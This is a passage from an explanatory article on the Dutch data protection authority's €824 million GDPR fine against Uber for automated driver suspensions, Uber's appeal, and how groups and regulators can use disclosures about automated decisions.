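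Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it strongly disagreed with the decision. It said its policies included human reviews and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent removals. When the authority announced the fine, Uber said it would appeal. It had done so by October, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. No court has yet given a final ruling.

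The courts will have to settle whether people took part in permanently removing drivers. But Uber defends the temporary suspensions mainly by saying that they were short and that drivers could dispute them. A later review could restore a driver's account, but it would not by itself replace the fares lost during the suspension.

Uber also argued that few drivers were affected, since in 2021 it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings. That figure covers only one year and leaves out suspensions for suspected fraud. PPC Land reports that the authority has not published its own total. The authority calculated the fine from Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 1.85 percent of that, and the GDPR allows up to 4 percent.

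### What groups and regulators can do with a disclosure

The drivers' complaint also led to two earlier fines, of €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers and €290 million in 2024 for transferring their data outside the EU. A single driver disputing his own suspension probably would not have achieved this.

Groups have an advantage partly because they can compare cases. The refused loan applicant can't tell from her own letter whether the lender treats her neighbourhood unfairly. Suppose a union or an advice centre collects the letters of 100 members from her area and 100 from elsewhere with similar incomes and debts. If the lender refused 45 of the first group and 30 of the second, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 3 percent of the time. This would not prove discrimination, partly because people who ask for advice aren't typical borrowers, but it would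 give a lawyer good reason to demand more information.

A regulator can demand that information directly. Article 58 of the GDPR lets it obtain all the personal data and other information it needs for an investigation, and its staff must keep business secrets confidential. Unlike an affected person, it can also hire specialists to study a formula that nobody has simplified. An explanation short enough for CK and full records that only an expert could use are therefore both necessary, because CK has to decide whether to complain and the regulator has to find out whether the explanation was true.

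Regulators are slow, however, and can take on only some complaints. The Uber drivers waited six years for the decision about their suspensions. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40 percent of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR had been annulled by courts or was still being challenged by companies. The drivers don't receive any of the Uber fine, even if it survives the appeal. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.
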